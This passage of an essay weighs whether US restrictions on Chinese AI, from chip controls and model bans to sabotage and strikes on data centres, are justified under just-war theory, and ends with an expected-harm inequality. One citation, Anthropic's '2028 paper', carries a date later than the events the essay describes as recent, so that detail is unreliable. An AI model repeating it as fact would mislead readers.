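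The timing of the agreements so far doesn't settle whether chip controls make agreement harder. The nuclear statement came two years after the first broad controls, so controls don't rule out every agreement. The incident channel came nine months after Trump allowed sales of the H200, which fits Ding's view that looser controls help. But Mythos appeared in between and frightened both governments, and that alone might explain why they wanted a channel.

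The next year should provide better evidence. If Anthropic is right, the rule on rented chips will hurt Chinese laboratories during 2027, and Beijing will then offer a concession it has so far refused, such as notice of its largest training runs. If Ding is right, Beijing will postpone the AI dialogue when Washington adds controls, or refuse to discuss testing until Washington lifts some. Supporters of restriction should worry if Beijing keeps attending friendly meetings and concedes nothing, because that would mean the controls were neither preventing talks nor improving them.

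Trump may also have less to offer by then. Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November, and many Democrats want tighter chip controls. The trade truce expires on 10 January. A formal treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the Senate, and a less formal agreement would depend on a president with two years left in office. If Chinese leaders doubt that an American promise would outlast him, they have good reason to keep building chips while they talk, however far behind they are.

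## When preventing a possible future harm is justified

Any agreement Chinese leaders sign will probably leave much of the misuse Americans fear unchecked. Washington therefore still has to decide whether it may hold China back because of something its government might do years from now. Premise 6 is that restriction does less harm than it prevents. Philosophers have long debated a harsher form of prevention, starting a war to remove a threat before it becomes imminent, and most would allow it rarely or never.

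### Why most writers wait for an imminent threat

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American philosopher Michael Walzer argued that a state may strike first against a "sufficient threat", where the enemy clearly intends to do harm, is preparing to do it, and will become much more dangerous if the state waits. Walzer thought Israel met this standard in June 1967, after Egypt had closed a strait to Israeli ships and massed troops near the border. He rejected going to war merely to stop a rival from growing stronger, as England and its allies did in the War of the Spanish Succession, when they feared a union of France and Spain. The argument for restricting China's AI is much closer to the Spanish case, because it rests on what China could do with more power.

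In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that an attack's imminence matters mainly as evidence that harm is coming and that nothing else will stop it. All defence is preventive, he says, since nobody can defend against harm that has already happened. He imagines a patient who will be completely paralysed in a week and whose enemy has written a detailed plan to kill him in hospital. The police don't believe the patient, and no other hospital can keep him alive. McMahan thinks the patient may kill his enemy now, although the attack is a week away.

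Governments seldom have evidence as good as an enemy's written plan. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, argues that a preventive war is far more likely than a pre-emptive one to rest on a mistake, and his main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When no weapons of mass destruction turned up, the American official John Bolton said the issue had been Iraq's capability, including its "coterie" of nuclear scientists. Shue replies that at least half the world's governments probably employ scientists who could build such weapons. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI by treating China's ability to build something dangerous as evidence that it intends to, when several laboratories in California have the same ability.

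McMahan also worries that prevention harms innocent people. He imagines a five-year-old with genes that make him more than 99 per cent certain to become a serial killer. Locking the boy away might be permissible, but it would wrong him, because he has done nothing yet, and society would owe him compensation. A preventive war similarly kills soldiers who have attacked nobody, many of whom would have left the army before any later aggression. McMahan concludes that such a war can be just in principle, for example if the other state has already committed a lesser offence that adds to the danger, but that it very rarely is in practice.

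Shue also considers the effect on other countries, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, who showed how fear of a surprise attack can cause one. If every state may strike first, each has more reason to fear its rival, and so more reason to strike. A general rule against striking first removes much of that fear. Shue allows one exception, for an enemy that will attack whatever you do, since threatening it gives it no new reason to attack.

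The legal philosopher David Luban came to a similar conclusion in his 2004 article *Preventive War*. He rejected a general right to preventive war because it would make wars too frequent, but defended a narrow right to it against rogue states, which combine militarism and a record of violence with a growing capacity to do harm. A summary in the Russian translation, Luban (2016), excludes threats to a country's interest in a higher standard of living and threats whose seriousness doesn't come from the target's deliberate actions. An American fear of losing markets to Chinese AI would therefore not justify preventive war, and the fear that a careless Chinese laboratory might lose control of its AI probably wouldn't either.

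Some writers would allow preventive force more readily. Posner and Sykes (2004), in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, use an economic model to argue that it may sometimes be proper to extend self-defence against rogue states to threats that aren't imminent. *The "Bush Doctrine"* objects that the United Nations Charter tries to reduce violence between states to zero, even when force would leave the world better off. Dipert (2021) reports game-theory simulations in which letting every nation fight preventive wars doesn't lead to more wars. This result challenges Shue and Luban, but it depends on how often the simulated states misjudge one another and how much damage each war does. Between nuclear powers, one mistake could do more damage than all the wars that the permission prevented.

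The best argument for acting early is that waiting can make a threat harder to stop. In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) observe that Britain and France had better reason to fear Germany in 1939 than in 1936, but by then Germany was harder to stop. Buchanan and Keohane would allow preventive force if the state first made its case to the UN Security Council and agreed to an impartial review afterwards. The reviewers could penalise either the state or its opponents, depending on who had been wrong.

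This scheme would work badly between the United States and China. Both have a veto in the Security Council, and Beijing would not accept Buchanan and Keohane's alternative, a coalition of democracies, as impartial. But Washington could adopt part of the scheme alone by publishing what it expects its chip controls to achieve and letting outsiders check the results.

### Whether the caution extends to chip controls

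Chip controls kill nobody directly, and a government can reverse them, so justifying them takes much weaker evidence than justifying a war. The worry about innocent victims is also weaker, because a Chinese laboratory has no right to buy Nvidia's chips, whereas a soldier has a right not to be killed. Under just-war theory, states should also try peaceful means before they fight, and export controls are one of those means.

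In 1999 the philosopher Joy Gordon compared economic sanctions to a siege, which hurts the weakest people first while the rulers stay comfortable. She had in mind the UN embargo on Iraq, which contributed to shortages of medicine and clean water. Chip controls are far milder because people don't need advanced chips to survive. But some of the harm still falls on Chinese citizens, who didn't choose their government and can't vote it out. Governments responded to criticism of broad embargoes with "smart" sanctions, which freeze the bank accounts of named officials. Chip controls can't be nearly that precise, because millions of people use the chips indirectly.

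A less deadly form of Schelling's circle also exists in trade. After Washington raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American factories need. Each side could describe its own restrictions as a defence against the other's.

Shue adds that a vague threat can help to deter an attack, because the other side avoids anything that might trigger it, but a vague preventive threat is counterproductive, because people who were never its targets start to prepare for it. American policy has changed direction several times since 2022, and its stated aims range from keeping chips out of weapons to winning a race for "global dominance". A Chinese company that only wants to translate documents can therefore reasonably conclude that it should stop depending on American suppliers. The November 2026 rule's exemption for systems that recommend products and videos is sensible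 because it shows some companies that they aren't the target.

### From refusing a sale to bombing a data centre

People use the restriction argument to defend very different measures, and just-war theory offers four tests for comparing them. A measure is necessary if nothing milder would work about as well. It is proportionate if the harm it can be expected to prevent outweighs the harm it does. It must also have a reasonable chance of success. Finally, it must discriminate, which for trade measures means sparing, as far as possible, people who threaten nobody.

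Refusing to sell advanced chips is fairly well justified. It would probably achieve only a delay of uncertain length, but it would also do limited harm. It is less clear that refusal is necessary, because suppliers could rent out chips instead, which is a milder option. In his ChinaTalk interview in early 2025, Amodei was less worried about rented chips because the supplier can cut off access instantly, while a laboratory that owns chips can train one model after another. He still wanted to stop large-scale renting. This suggests allowing small rentals and refusing large ones, which is roughly the rule the Commerce Department adopted in November 2026.

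Barring access to American models is even easier to reverse, and it does little harm to most Chinese users, because they can switch to a Chinese model that is about half a year behind. For the same reason, it does little to prevent ordinary use of AI, though it matters more for unusually dangerous models and for preventing distillation. A ban based on who owns a company separates dangerous users from harmless ones poorly. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers, which Chhabra described to the Senate, excludes a Chinese-owned dental business in Singapore along with a supplier to the Chinese army.

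Some Americans also want to ban Chinese open-weight models in the US. Amodei opposes this because he thinks it would probably fail. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), he argued that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He also acknowledged that a ban would protect companies like his from competition, so his opposition deserves some credit from anyone worried about self-interest in the argument for restriction.

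Pressing allies to join makes success much more likely, because the Netherlands makes the machines that China most needs. But it raises a new moral problem, because Washington is then making Dutch as well as American companies give up revenue, for a judgement that Dutch voters may not share. The November rule likewise restricts chips going to countries such as Indonesia and Brazil, which don't threaten the United States. McMahan's point about the quarantined boy applies here too. If Washington restricts harmless people for everybody's safety, it owes them something, such as guaranteed supplies of chips or a share of the cost. Lango, in *Preventive Wars, Just War Principles, and the United Nations*, also considers whether the body that acts has legitimate authority. Washington's claim to that authority would be stronger if allied governments helped to write the rules.

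Sabotage can be more precisely targeted than any trade measure. If the plan works, a hacker can ruin one military training run without affecting any hospital's computers. But Stuxnet also spread to tens of thousands of computers outside Iran. Sabotage is normally secret, so neither voters nor allies can check the evidence for it. Secrecy also makes it hard for the victim to know when the sabotage has ended, which gives the victim a reason to retaliate or hide its AI projects. Sabotage may not be necessary even if trade controls stop working, because resilience and secure laboratories would still be available, and neither requires breaking into a rival's computers.

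An open attack on Chinese data centres fails all four tests on current evidence. McMahan's best real example of justified prevention is Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. Iraq was still officially at war with Israel, an official newspaper in Baghdad had said the reactor was for use against "the Zionist enemy", and bombing it after it started up would have spread radioactive material. McMahan praises the raid for killing nobody, but it killed a French technician and, by most accounts, ten Iraqi soldiers. The raid may also have backfired, since some historians think it pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger, secret weapons programme.

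China's AI projects are much harder to stop than Osirak was. They use many data centres, they serve civilians as well as the army, and China can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Kissinger, in *The Rules on Preventive Force*, warned that threatening an established nuclear power with a first strike might tempt it to strike first. He thought the United States was unlikely to use force against such a power unless that power was attacking someone or about to. Arbel and Tokson call using a superweapon on a peaceful competitor "a moral abomination". That seems right, but it doesn't settle what to do about a competitor that is about to become aggressive.

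### Denying dominance without denying medicine

Amodei wants to deny authoritarian countries military dominance without denying them AI's benefits. A chip control can't directly block the first while allowing the second, because the buyer can change a chip's use after inspectors leave.

Controls can, however, distinguish between uses by how much computing power they need. Under the November rule's limit on rented computing power, a hospital could still run a good diagnostic model, but a laboratory could not train a frontier one. Controls can also leave out less dangerous products. Amodei told ChinaTalk that there was no reason to stop exporting games consoles. But the amount of computing power is only a rough guide to its purpose. A drone needs very little once its software is trained, while a project to design new medicines may need thousands of chips.

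Amodei proposes keeping the models in American data centres and renting Chinese customers access to them. Customers could use the models for drug development or cheaper energy, while the supplier blocked requests about hydrogen bombs or finding nuclear submarines. This would separate prosperity from military power far better than chip controls do, but it would still let through many requests that serve both, such as planning deliveries or improving a machine's cameras. A faster-growing economy also helps to pay for an army, so no filter can separate the two completely.

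Anthropic now does the opposite of what he proposed. Because of its ban, a researcher in China who wants help with a cancer drug can't legitimately use its models. The company has a reasonable defence, since fraudulent customers have distilled its models and it can't easily check who is behind a Chinese account. But these same problems would make the plan hard to carry out. Anthropic writes in its 2028 paper that it does not seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people, and this is probably sincere, but its policies harm some of those interests.

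Restriction would also have drawbacks for people in poorer countries. In Anthropic's worse scenario, Chinese companies offer them cheaper and slightly weaker AI, which Anthropic sees as a source of influence for Beijing. A business in Kenya might see only a lower price. If restriction works, that business pays more or waits longer for AI, though it may also be safer if the alternative is AI that the Chinese government can switch off during a dispute.

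### Whether China could use the same argument

404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* notes, in response to Amodei, that China isn't the only country that can use AI militarily. McMahan raises the same problem about the Iraq war. The Bush administration's main grounds for attacking were that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, had recently fought an aggressive war and had threatened the United States. Critics pointed out that Iraq could truthfully have said the same about the United States. McMahan concludes that anyone who defends prevention has to state conditions they would accept if every country applied them.

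A Chinese official could make a fairly good case for restricting American AI on the same grounds. American companies lead in AI, American forces used it in the raid on Venezuela, and the American government has announced that it is racing for global dominance. Most Americans would be annoyed if China refused to sell rare earths to American chipmakers for these reasons, but they could hardly object in principle. Almost all of them would call it aggression if China ruined a training run at OpenAI. Supporters of restriction can therefore accept a general rule that lets countries refuse to trade on these grounds, but probably not one that permits sabotage.

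Their natural reply is that the two governments differ morally. McMahan agrees that only an unjust threat can justify defence, and a police officer may disarm a robber even though the robber may not disarm the officer. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that someone could have moral grounds for wanting the United States to win if liberal democracies were much less likely to abuse a decisive advantage. Amodei told ChinaTalk that his view would be completely different if China had become more liberal. His principle is therefore about authoritarian government rather than China, which makes it more consistent than patriotism. It also commits him to wanting limits on the American government's AI if elections and courts ever stopped restraining that government.

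The moral difference between the two governments is real, and it gives people who value freedom a good reason to prefer an American lead. But it can't be the basis for a rule between the two countries. McMahan observes that most citizens of most countries believe that the threats they face are unjust and the threats they pose are just. If the better government were allowed to strike first, Washington and Beijing would each conclude that the rule allowed it to strike. A rule that keeps the peace has to depend on something both can observe, such as whether anyone has broken into a data centre.

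China also doesn't fit Shue's exception for an enemy that will attack whatever you do. It has expanded its chip programme in response to controls and agreed to talks on AI accidents. Threatening a government that responds to its rival's actions can make it more dangerous, so the argument against a general right to strike first applies fully to China.

### The weighing as an inequality

Even a measure that passes these tests may do more harm than good. The comparison in premise 6 can be written as an inequality. Restriction is favoured if

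r × H > q × D + L

- r is how much restriction reduces the chance of harmful Chinese dominance.
- H is how much worse that dominance would be than dominance by the alternative winner.
- q is how much restriction adds to the chance of war or of losing control of AI.
- D is the harm from such a disaster.
- L is the ordinary cost, such as lost trade and slower medical research.

Suppose r is 0.05, H is 40, D is 100 and L is 0.5. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The benefit is 0.05 × 40 = 2.0. If restriction adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster (q = 0.01), the harm is 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5, so restriction passes. If it adds two points, the harm is 2.5 and restriction fails. The result changes at q = 0.015, and nobody can estimate the chance of a war that precisely.

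Supporters can reply that q might be negative. If a large American lead deterred Chinese aggression, or gave laboratories time to make AI safer, restriction would reduce the chance of disaster and pass easily. The evidence on how companies have used their lead so far makes it doubtful that they would spend the time on safety, but a government could make them do so.

The answer also depends on who is judging the harm. An Indonesian who thinks Chinese dominance would be only slightly worse than American dominance might set H at 20. The benefit then falls to 1.0, and restriction is not justified even at q = 0.01. The same policy could therefore be reasonable for Americans but not for the Indonesians whom the US government asks to support it.

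The inequality leaves out the possibility that neither country might dominate without restriction, which Amodei's own hopes for an American lead make important. Suppose Chinese dominance would be a harm of 60 and American dominance a harm of 20, which gives the same H of 40. If restriction also adds 0.05 to the chance of American dominance where neither country would otherwise have dominated, it does a further 1.0 of harm. At q = 0.01, the total harm is then 2.5 and restriction is not justified. Restriction could also prevent Chinese dominance and leave a balance of power instead of an American victory, in which case the benefit is based on the full 60 rather than 40.

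A government should also make this calculation separately for each measure it adds. Suppose chip controls alone have an r of 0.05 and a q of 0.005, so they do 2.0 of good and 1.0 of harm. Adding sabotage raises r to 0.06 and q to 0.015. The whole package still passes, with 2.4 of good against 2.0 of harm, but sabotage has added only 0.4 of good and 1.0 of harm. Officials who judge only the package could approve a dangerous measure because a milder one makes the total look acceptable.

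Critics object to such sums because invented numbers can look like measurements, and people who already favour a policy tend to choose numbers that support it. Very large harms are a particular problem because they can decide the result without any evidence about China. If someone sets H at a million because tyranny might last forever, even a tiny r can justify almost any measure. Similarly, a tiny q is enough to rule out almost any measure if D is set at a million because AI might kill everyone.

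In the sum, killing a Chinese engineer today is also just another harm to weigh against a possible later benefit. McMahan would give the engineer more protection, because she has done nothing to make herself liable to attack. A sum for a single decision can also leave out what other governments learn from that decision, which Shue and Luban consider one of the main dangers of prevention.

These are good reasons not to base the decision on the calculation alone, particularly when it involves force. But an official who approves sabotage of a Chinese laboratory has already assumed that q is small, even if nobody wrote that down, and the assumption is easier to question when it is on paper.
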